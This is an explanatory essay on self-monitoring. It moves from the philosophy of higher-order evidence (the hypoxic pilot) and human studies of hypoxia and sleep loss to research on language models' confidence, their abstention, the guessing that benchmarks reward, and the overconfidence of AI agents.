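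| How she checks her attempts | Ordinary failures missed | Failures from the impairment missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, with no impairment | 20 of 100 | None occur | 20 |
| Once, with the impairment | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 |
| Twice, with the impairment | 2 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 34 |
| Once, with the impairment and the instrument | 10 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 14 |

Sosa thinks higher levels of assessment bring diminishing returns. The table gives one reason why they may, because further levels add little when they depend on the same brain in the same condition. The table also partly supports Kornblith, since how useful a check is here depends entirely on which errors it catches. But a fallible check that nobody has checked can still be quite useful.

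Most of the danger will not show in her overall record. Suppose she makes 100 of her 1,000 attempts while impaired. When her monitor flags nothing, she is wrong about 1% of the time if she is well (10 of 860 attempts) and 44% of the time if she is impaired (40 of 90). The average over both conditions is about 5%, which may seem reassuring, but she cannot tell from the inside which rate applies.

### Monitoring that works only when one is well

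Sosa discusses a similar difficulty in a 2019 essay that Wu examines. He says the inner part of a reflective competence consists of "responsiveness to warning signs that the first-order complete competence might be missing". To test whether a person has it, we ask whether she would correctly judge that she can tell the colour of a wall, for example. The test is fair only if she is awake and alert and any signs of a problem would be available to her.

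When the question is whether one is dreaming, anyone who satisfies the conditions of the test is bound to pass it, because someone who is awake cannot be wrong in judging that she is not asleep. Sosa accepts that the condition "trivially guarantees" this. The guarantee is nearly useless for self-monitoring. A smoke alarm that never rings would also pass every test in a house that is not on fire. We want to know how the person would judge if she were not alert, and the test excludes that case.

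Sosa sets a stricter standard in a 2010 paper. He says that a person is badly placed to judge whether she has a first-order competence if there would be no signs of its absence, even if she does have it. By this standard, a pilot who is getting enough oxygen but would feel just as well without it lacks the second-order competence. This seems the better standard for deciding whose self-assessments to rely on. The pilot need not be negligent on an ordinary flight, since he may assume that the air is fine until he has reason to doubt it.

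Wu objects that Sosa only postpones the problem. Reflective knowledge was supposed to offer more than the fact that our faculties are working, but whether we have it depends on another fact, that our second-order competence is in suitable conditions. The objection is serious if the aim is to answer a sceptic, who can challenge any such fact. A pilot has more modest aims, and it may be enough for him if the conditions for his second-order competence seldom fail at the same time as his faculties.

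### The hypoxic pilot

The philosopher Adam Elga describes a pilot whom ground control warns that his air may soon be short of oxygen. The shortage, called hypoxia, would slightly impair his reasoning without his noticing. In a common version of the example, the pilot has just calculated that he has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. He rechecks the calculation, and it still looks right. Suppose that it *is* right, and that his oxygen is normal. Should he become less confident that he has enough fuel?

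Philosophers call the warning higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well he has reasoned and not how much fuel is in the tank.

David Christensen, in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), argues that a person in this sort of position should lower his confidence. He should set his calculation aside and ask how likely someone in his position would be to get it right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he is impaired, and that the invented error rates above apply. Feeling well lowers that chance only to about 48%, because he would very probably feel well whether or not he was impaired. The chance that his calculation is wrong is then about 22%, although without the warning it would have seemed to be about 1%.

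The main objection is that the pilot has to ignore reasoning that is in fact good. Christensen accepts this and says that higher-order evidence can force a person to fall short of one rational ideal to respect another. It is also unclear how much the pilot should set aside. He must reason about hypoxia to work out the 22%, and if he sets aside everything that thin air might have affected, he will have nothing left to reason with.

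Elga offers a rule that connects a person's opinions with his doubts about how rational they are, in *The Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock and the New Rational Reflection Principle* (2013). Let P stand for the pilot's own probabilities and P′ for a set of probabilities that might be the ideal response to his evidence. For any claim H,

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal).

If he assumes that certain opinions are ideal, he should adopt the opinions that someone who held them would have after learning that they were ideal. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that the ideal opinion, adjusted in this way, gives a 95% probability that he has enough fuel, and a 40% chance that it gives 50%. His own confidence should then be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. He can doubt his own rationality in this way and still be rational.

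The rule shows the pilot how to combine his doubts with his opinions about the fuel. But he still has to estimate the 60% and 40% figures with the reasoning that the warning gives him reason to doubt. An impaired pilot could follow the rule exactly and still be sure of himself, because he is sure that his opinions are ideal.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that the pilot has to lower his confidence at all. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014), she argues that if a way of reasoning is correct, misleading evidence that one has gone wrong does not make it incorrect. We could add a rule about when to stop trusting one's reasoning, but a person could also receive evidence that he had misapplied that rule, so we would need another. This regress resembles Kornblith's. Ignoring the warning still seems wrong, and *Unreasonable Knowledge* (2010) explains why. The pilot may know that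 he has enough fuel, but he is unreasonable, because someone disposed to ignore such warnings will often hold on to false beliefs.

The usual objection is that her view allows clashing beliefs. The pilot could apparently be right to think, "I have enough fuel, although I probably made a mistake working that out." Most people would find this irrational. It would also be poor advice, since an impaired pilot would think he was one of the lucky ones who had reasoned correctly.

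The disagreement matters less for what the pilot should do. If running out of fuel would kill everyone on board, he may need to be 99.9% sure before he flies past a nearer airport, and Christensen's figure of 78% and Elga's of 77% are both far too low. Lasonen-Aarnio can agree that a pilot with good dispositions would land early, or put on an oxygen mask and redo the calculation, which would tell him much more than redoing it without the mask.

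### Thin air, alcohol and lost sleep

How often the same cause damages both a performance and the monitoring of it is an empirical question. *Cognition and Metacognition at Extreme Altitudes on Mount Everest* (1990), by Nelson and colleagues, reports that climbers above 6,400 metres recalled general knowledge as accurately and as fast as before. But their feeling of knowing, the sense that they would recognise an answer they could not recall, became weaker, and it was still weaker after they returned to Kathmandu. In an earlier experiment by Nelson and others, alcohol impaired recall without affecting the monitoring of it.

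So a single cause can affect performance and monitoring separately, and the hypothetical impairment above is only one possibility. But the climbers' recall was intact, so the study could not show whether people notice when hypoxia makes them worse at something.

Cable (2003), in *In-flight Hypoxia Incidents in Military Aircraft*, reviewed incidents involving 29 aircrew in the Australian forces from 1990 to 2001. About three-quarters of the aircrew recognised that they were hypoxic. Cable takes this as evidence that training in the symptoms works. It shows at least that trained people can often recognise their own hypoxia. But the true proportion is probably lower, because a pilot who never noticed a mild episode and got home safely would not report it.

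*The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen et al., 2003) provides the clearest evidence of a widening gap between how impaired people are and how they feel. The experiment involved 48 healthy adults in a laboratory. Some were allowed four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and others went without sleep for three nights. Participants regularly took tests of attention, memory and mental arithmetic, and rated how sleepy they felt.

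People who spent four or six hours in bed each night performed worse and worse over the two weeks, and the four-hour group did worse than the six-hour group. By the end, some of their deficits were as large as those after two nights without sleep. But their ratings of their own sleepiness rose in the first few days and only slightly after that, and did not differ significantly between the two groups.

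A person in the second week of short nights will therefore rate her sleepiness nearly the same as she did several days earlier, although she is considerably more impaired. Van Dongen and colleagues conclude that the participants were largely unaware of their growing deficits. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the ratings, because participants rated how sleepy they felt, not how well they expected to perform. Someone could feel no sleepier than last week and still infer from the number of short nights that her reactions must be slower.

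### Checks that do not depend on how one feels

That inference relies on a calendar instead of a feeling, and other checks work the same way. A pilot can wear a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate the oxygen level in the blood. Its reading can be wrong, for example if his fingers are cold, but hypoxia does not inflate the reading as it inflates his confidence. The oximeter can therefore catch many of the failures he would miss, even if it is not very accurate.

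A pilot can also set a limit in advance. In the United States, the general rule is that pilots must use extra oxygen whenever the cabin pressure is equivalent to an altitude above 14,000 feet (about 4,270 metres), and after half an hour above 12,500 feet, however clear-headed they feel. A fixed limit is crude, because some pilots would be safe a little higher and others are impaired lower down. But an impaired pilot needs less judgment to follow it than to assess himself.

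The pilot still has to respond properly to what he reads. In his 2004 reply to Kornblith, Sosa says that what we learn by consulting others should influence our beliefs only after we have weighed it by our own reflection. That is sensible advice for someone who is well, but a hypoxic pilot may explain away a low oximeter reading by deciding that his fingers must be cold. He would do better to decide before takeoff, while he can still reflect reliably, that he will put on his mask at any reading below, say, 90% and think about the cause afterwards.

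If a pilot lands safely because of an oximeter, it may seem that we should credit the oximeter rather than his competence. This doubt does not arise when someone learns from others how to monitor himself. Carter imagines that Stephen Curry consults doctors and the statistician Nate Silver until he can reliably recognise the signs that his muscles are about to fail. Curry got the ability from other people, but it is now his. An oximeter differs because it keeps doing part of the work during the flight. However, an archer's glasses also do part of the work while she shoots, and we still credit her hits to her skill.

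Who deserves credit for a safe outcome seems to depend on why the check was there and why it worked. Suppose a pilot knows he cannot feel hypoxia coming on, so he buys an oximeter, learns its faults and decides how to respond to its readings. He has assessed his own limits aptly, and that assessment guides how he flies. Another pilot, who has never thought about hypoxia, lands safely because his employer secretly fitted a system that brings the aircraft down when cabin pressure falls. His safe descent manifests the engineers' competence, not his own.

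On Sosa's account, the first pilot's oximeter could count as part of his situation, like the light an archer needs to see the target. If its battery runs out, he keeps his skill at using the oximeter but loses the complete competence to monitor his oxygen. He should therefore check the battery before take-off, while he is still fit to judge.

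## Whether language models can tell when they will be wrong

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, one short piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

A model that assesses its own answer has much the same problem as a pilot checking for hypoxia without an oximeter, because the same system produces both the answer and the assessment. If the model learned a falsehood in training, it may give a wrong answer and also rate it as likely to be correct. But unlike with a pilot, researchers can ask a model the same question a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts, read its internal states, and change those states to observe the effects.

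Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that models can to some extent distinguish the questions they get right from those they get wrong. Later researchers have asked what this ability consists of and whether models use it when deciding whether to answer.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in four main ways:

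- **The probability of its answer.** A model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. In a multiple-choice test, its confidence in option B is the probability it gives to "B".
- **A stated percentage.** The researcher asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, and it writes a number or a phrase such as "highly likely".
- **Agreement among repeated answers.** Models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model gives the same answer 18 times out of 20, its confidence by this measure is 0.9.
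- **A probe.** While a model processes a question, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that a researcher fits to these numbers to predict something, such as whether the answer will be right.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a model always gives 1887 as the year a minor poet died, but writes "1887" half the time and "in the year 1887" the other half. Each wording has a probability of only 0.5, although both mean the same thing. The percentage the model states may differ from both measures, because it is also generated text. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a study in which models rated their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100, and over three-quarters of the ratings fell on just three values. Ratings on a scale of 0 to 20 were more informative. A probe may detect information that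 is missing from the model's words, but it has to be trained on questions whose answers the researcher already has, and it may not work on new topics.

The way confidence is measured also affects how good a model's self-monitoring looks. One score for monitoring is the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which is 1 when confidence reflects all the information behind an answer. Liu and colleagues report ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 in a study that used answer probabilities, and 0.62 to 0.92 in one that used stated confidence. The two studies tested different models on different questions, so the confidence measure may not explain the whole gap.

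### Whether confidence guides the choice to answer

A researcher may be able to read a model's confidence even if the model, like Nelson and Narens's spy, cannot act on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested in four phases whether models act on their confidence.

In the first phase, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They could not abstain, so the option of abstaining could not influence their confidence. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted using separate questions to match success rates. They also asked each model to rate how likely its answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 63.7% right.

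The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The instructions said that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as did the question's difficulty, the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the question's topic and wording. At a confidence of 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

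GPT-4o's decisions about whether to answer depended on its confidence, but abstaining improved its accuracy only slightly. The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested are a useful comparison, because those who chose from five options had almost the same success rate as GPT-4o when they had to answer every question.

| | Correct when forced to answer | Accuracy when free to skip | Quantity when free to skip |
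|---|---|---|---|
| Students, mild penalty | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 69.1% | 30.0% |

The students gave up fewer correct answers than GPT-4o and gained much more accuracy. The comparison is rough, since the questions differed and GPT-4o had no points to win or lose. Still, GPT-4o's confidence was informative enough for it to do far better. On the separate questions, its answer probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90. If the probabilities worked as well on the test questions and the ROC curve had a typical shape, GPT-4o would have been right more than 90% of the time by answering only the 434 questions it was most confident about. Its weakness here seems to be more in control than in monitoring.

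In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by directly changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose activations are open to inspection. They took its average activations on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and subtracted the average on 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, at various strengths while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of these questions without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

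This is good evidence that these activations help to cause abstention, but it is less clear that they represent the chance of being right. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence here as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option. Since a model abstains when the abstain option is the most probable, they may have isolated a tendency to answer rather than an assessment of the answer. Their statistical analysis has the same problem, because it attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, which is close to being the choice itself.

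In the fourth phase, the instructions told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a certain threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, so they could follow such a policy to some degree. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence this gives about 46%. Told to answer if it was more than 60% confident, GPT-4o would therefore usually have abstained at a confidence of 80%.

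Gemma hardly abstained under the first version of the instruction, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their experiments show that confidence can guide abstention in models that abstain reasonably often, but a user cannot count on a given model to abstain that often.

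The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the answer probabilities did, and the two measures correlated only at about 0.3 to 0.4. Yet each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. Kumaran and colleagues infer that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state. Probes on Gemma's activations supported this, since they could predict both measures. But the probes distinguished right from wrong answers no better than the answer probabilities did (an AUC of 0.59 against 0.62), so there was no sign that the activations held further information about which answers were correct.

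### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, developers could train the model to assess itself. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten fairly small open models and then examined what the models had learned. Before answering each multiple-choice question on science, medicine or arithmetic, a model predicted how likely it was to get the question right. Yax and colleagues tested the models on topics they had left out of the training.

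Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of the models' stated confidence, but the trained models could clearly predict their accuracy to some extent.

There are two things they might have been predicting. One is accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The other is consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on a single option, whether or not that option is correct:

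consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all options are equally probable. The table gives invented examples with four options.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Correct option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
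| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0 |

A monitor that follows consistency would treat the first two cases alike, although the model is right in one and wrong in the other.

On the medical and scientific questions, the trained models' predictions mostly tracked how consistent their answers were. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on medical questions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When it reliably chose the same wrong option, it predicted that it would do well. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

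Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic topics they left out of training closely resembled those they kept, while a medical model might be trained on other specialities and then tested on ophthalmology. In a further test that supported this explanation, models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on new arithmetic questions but followed consistency on questions about medicine or science.

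Training seems to teach a model two ways to judge whether its answer is right. One is to estimate how consistently it would give the same answer, which works on any subject but misses errors that it makes consistently. The other is to learn how well it does on familiar kinds of question, as an outside observer could by keeping score. This doesn't help with unfamiliar kinds of question, just as an archer's records at 60 metres don't show how well she would shoot at a distance she has never tried.

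Consistency reflects something about the model, not just the question's wording, since a probe halfway through the network, well before the model computes its answer, could still track it. But it reflects what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true. Yax and colleagues suggest that errors a model makes with high consistency may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. People who confidently name Sydney as Australia's capital have the same problem. This limit may be weaker for larger models or for models that reason before they answer, neither of which the experiment covered.

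### How monitoring varies by model and subject

Koriat and Goldsmith's method also works on models. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions on six kinds of task, including learning made-up words, comparing numbers and understanding what other people believe. After nearly every answer, Cacioli asked the model whether it would keep or withdraw it. A model that monitors itself well should withdraw a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. The table shows the difference between the two withdrawal rates for some of the models, averaged over five tasks.

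| Model | Rank by accuracy, out of 19 | Wrong answers withdrawn minus right answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | +39.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | +31.6 points |
| Qwen 80B Instruct | 12 | +29.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | +27.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | +5.1 points |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4 | +1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 points |

Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept almost every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1, which is not in the ranking, withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Eight models withdrew wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones.

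The correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal gap was 0.16, close to zero, which suggests that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it monitors itself. Cacioli overstates the pattern by describing the rankings by accuracy and by monitoring as largely inverted. The battery also included six trick questions. Of the 20 models, 17 got all six wrong, and all 17 kept every wrong answer and bet that it was right.

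The results for single tasks are less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 8 points on learning words and 93 points on comparing numbers. But it got only two of the 88 number questions wrong, and the 93-point gap depends on it having withdrawn both of those answers. Cacioli also asked each model each question only once.

In a further task, the models chose whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli takes this as a sign that it can assess its answers afterwards but does not regulate itself beforehand. But the payoffs may explain the result more simply. Answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of success is above one half, and Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so it had little reason to choose another option.

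In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks, from coding to moral judgment. After each answer, the models rated their confidence, their ability and the effort the task had taken, among other things. Failures were easier to predict on tasks that mainly required recalling facts than on tasks that required several steps of reasoning. Ratings of confidence and ability were the most useful for recall tasks, while ratings of effort were the most useful for reasoning tasks, where high effort was a sign of likely failure.

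In most cases the best of seven ratings predicted failure better than confidence did, by about 7 to 10 points of AUC on average. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose the best rating after seeing the results, which somewhat exaggerates its advantage. They leave open whether the effort ratings reflect anything inside the model. However, larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings do more than describe the question.

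Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This usually improves the answers, but its effect on monitoring is unclear. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which longer reasoning made models better at manipulating digits but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that models' confidence matches their success rate more closely when they reason step by step. These findings could both be true, because the first concerns discrimination and the second concerns calibration.

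Cacioli's results are also mixed. Qwen 80B Think, which reasons at length, kept nearly all its answers, while the version that does not was fairly selective about which to keep. DeepSeek R1 also reasons at length but withdrew nearly all its answers, while its sister model V3.2 kept almost all of its own on the one task for which Cacioli reports the comparison. Long reasoning may give a model more chances to find reasons for or against an answer.

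Liu and colleagues find that larger models are somewhat better at self-monitoring overall, though the comparisons are few and scattered. They also report a study in which people could adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done, but models struggled to do so.

### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the answers would have shown that they were guesses, but the model gave them anyway. Kalai and colleagues trace this behaviour to the two stages of training.

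In the first stage, the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. They imagine using the model to sort an even mixture of true and false statements, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. The model's own rate of error is then at least

2 × (the sorter's rate of error) − |V|/|E| − δ.

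|V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is usually small after the first stage. For birthdays, there are 364 false dates for every true one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If nothing in the text reveals a person's birthday, the sorter can do little better than toss a coin and will be wrong about half the time. The model will then be wrong nearly every time it names a date. By a related argument, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

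In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful and compare it with others on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test has 100 questions, and two models can each reliably answer 60 of them. On the other 40, a guess has a 20% chance of being right. A model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 68 on average, so developers who choose models by such scores will end up with models that guess.

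Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the established tests. They think adding a few tests for made-up answers would not be enough, because so many other tests would still reward guessing. For instance, a test could subtract a point for each wrong answer. The honest model would still score 60, but the guesser would fall to 60 + 8 − 32 = 36.

The instructions should also state the penalty for a wrong answer. Without it, even a model that judges its chances well can't work out how confident it should be before answering.

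Such a penalty discourages guessing only when the model can tell that it is guessing. Suppose both models in the example also hold firm but false beliefs on ten more questions. Each would answer all ten and lose ten points, even if it applied the right threshold. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study knew the penalty and still gave many wrong answers to the deceptive questions. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that models have the same problem. Training with penalties might correct false beliefs on questions like those the model was trained on, but it would probably still rely on consistency for unfamiliar questions.

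A narrower form of Kalai and colleagues' argument still holds despite this objection. Better scoring can remove the reward for guesses that a model could have recognised as guesses, but it cannot by itself make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How often models hold back

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built a test with the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues favour. The test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining earns nothing. The score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

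When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The table shows four of the models. The figures for wrong answers and all the scores except the first are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct as a share of correct and wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
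| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 54% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 42% | About −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 44% | About −10 |

GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus but scored lower because it answered far more wrongly. Jackson and colleagues also calculate a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get fully right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, at 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

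A low hallucination rate does not prove good monitoring, because a model could achieve one by randomly declining to answer. To rule this out, we would need to know how often Haiku is right when it has to answer every question. Hampton made his monkeys take some of the tests for the same reason.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues included such forced tests by giving six models a set of hard tasks, first without the option to abstain and then with it. In another version, the model had to consider how much effort the task would take before deciding whether to abstain. They scored each model's decisions from 0 to 1. A model scored high if it abstained on most of the questions it would get wrong and few of those it would get right.

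| Model | Correct when forced to answer | Accuracy when free to abstain | Accuracy after considering effort | Quality of abstention after considering effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 39.4% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 0.55 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 0.07 |
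| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 0.06 |

The option to abstain made every model more accurate, but never by more than about six percentage points. Considering effort first helped Claude a good deal and the others little or not at all. Even then, only Gemini was right on more than half of the questions it answered. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the other five would have scored higher by declining every question. These figures may not hold for the stronger models released since.

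The results for Gemini and the open models that gained little show why developers should measure monitoring and control separately. These models' advance ratings of effort and ability helped predict whether they would succeed at a task, yet the models seldom abstained on questions they were going to get wrong. More training in self-assessment might do little for such a model, because it already produces a usable estimate but doesn't act on it. A developer could instead compare the estimate with a threshold outside the model and withhold answers whose estimates fall short.

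## AI agents that must decide whether to attempt a task

Withholding a doubtful answer is fairly simple when the answer is the whole task. But an "agent", a language model that does longer jobs in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs commands, has to judge its chances of success before it starts, while it works and when it thinks it has finished. An early mistake can spoil all the later steps, and the agent may do irreversible harm.

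### How small risks add up

Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and a single error ruins the job, the agent succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Over 100 steps its chance falls to 13%. To reach 90% over 20 steps, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

A small error in an agent's estimate of its reliability per step becomes a large error over a whole task. An agent that believes it is 99.5% reliable per step but is actually 98% reliable will expect to complete a 20-step task 90% of the time, but will complete it only 67% of the time.

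Real errors are rarely independent, and an agent can sometimes repair them. If the agent in the example noticed and fixed half of its errors, it would in effect get each step right 99% of the time, and its chance of finishing the job would rise to 82%. An agent that monitors its work can therefore improve its chance of success as well as measure it. Success still tends to fall as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that on embodied tasks, in which a model directs a body such as a robot's, GPT-5 variants succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 7% on the longest.

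An agent should be more confident before taking an action it cannot undo. Suppose deleting the right files saves ten minutes, and restoring the wrong ones from a backup takes ten minutes. If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should be more than 10/20, or 50%, sure it has the right files before deleting them. Without a backup, a wrong deletion might destroy a week's work, say 2,400 minutes, and the threshold rises to 2,400/2,410, or 99.6%. An agent that is 90% sure should make a backup first.

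The agent should change its estimate as it works, but only in response to evidence. If it has checked the first ten of its 20 steps and found them correct, its chance of finishing is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If it has not checked them, the chance is still 67%. Evidence will raise the estimate on some tasks and lower it on others, and over many tasks these changes should cancel out. A calibrated agent's *average* estimate therefore equals its success rate at every stage, so an average that drifts up or down must be wrong at some point.

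### Predictions before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

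Overconfidence persists in a much stronger model working on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already settled them or the statement was faulty. For the other 87, the model predicted an average success rate of 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%).

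Its estimates still contained useful information. It solved 3 of the 61 problems it had rated below 70%, 3 of the 17 it had rated in the seventies and 3 of the 8 it had rated in the eighties. It failed on the only one it had rated at 90%. A mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problem to try first, but not whether any was worth a month of her time. With only nine successes, some of them closely related, even the ranking is uncertain.

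The model picked the problems itself, which probably widened the gap. When estimates are noisy, the tasks with the highest estimates include many where the model has overestimated its chance of success. But any agent that chooses its own work will always face this problem.

### Predictions during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 difficult software repairs. At each stage, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance that the repair would succeed. It could read the code but not run it. In one version, the copy first had to look for bugs in the finished repair. The table shows the averages, some calculated from the published gaps between predicted and actual success.

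| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted three-quarters through | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished repair did not make the copies better at telling good work from bad. Their AUC was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it, although the sample is too small to show that they got worse. In one case, a copy gave a small, plausible repair an 85% chance of success, but the repair failed. A copy that was looking for bugs gave the same repair a 25% chance because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information.

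The search for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by about the same amount on good and bad repairs, so a developer with a record of past results could have corrected the estimates just as well without the search. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell further on the bad repairs, but this difference could be due to chance.

A second opinion from another company's model would seldom have helped. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the repair was more likely to succeed or fail, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

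Claude's average estimate also fell, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and its confidence dropped slightly more on the repairs that succeeded than on those that failed. When Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for an estimate after every step of a similar set of repairs, the Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly grew sure of the repairs they would get right, and more slowly of the ones they would get wrong. Models that reason at length before acting did no better.

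The contrast may have arisen because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a fresh copy. An agent that has just spent forty steps on a half-finished repair may judge it more favorably than a fresh copy would. This is only a guess, since the models and tasks also differed.

Final estimates are much better on some other tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult questions, many requiring long web searches, and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, no measure of confidence had an average AUC above 0.60. At the end, the models' stated confidence reached an AUC of 0.85.

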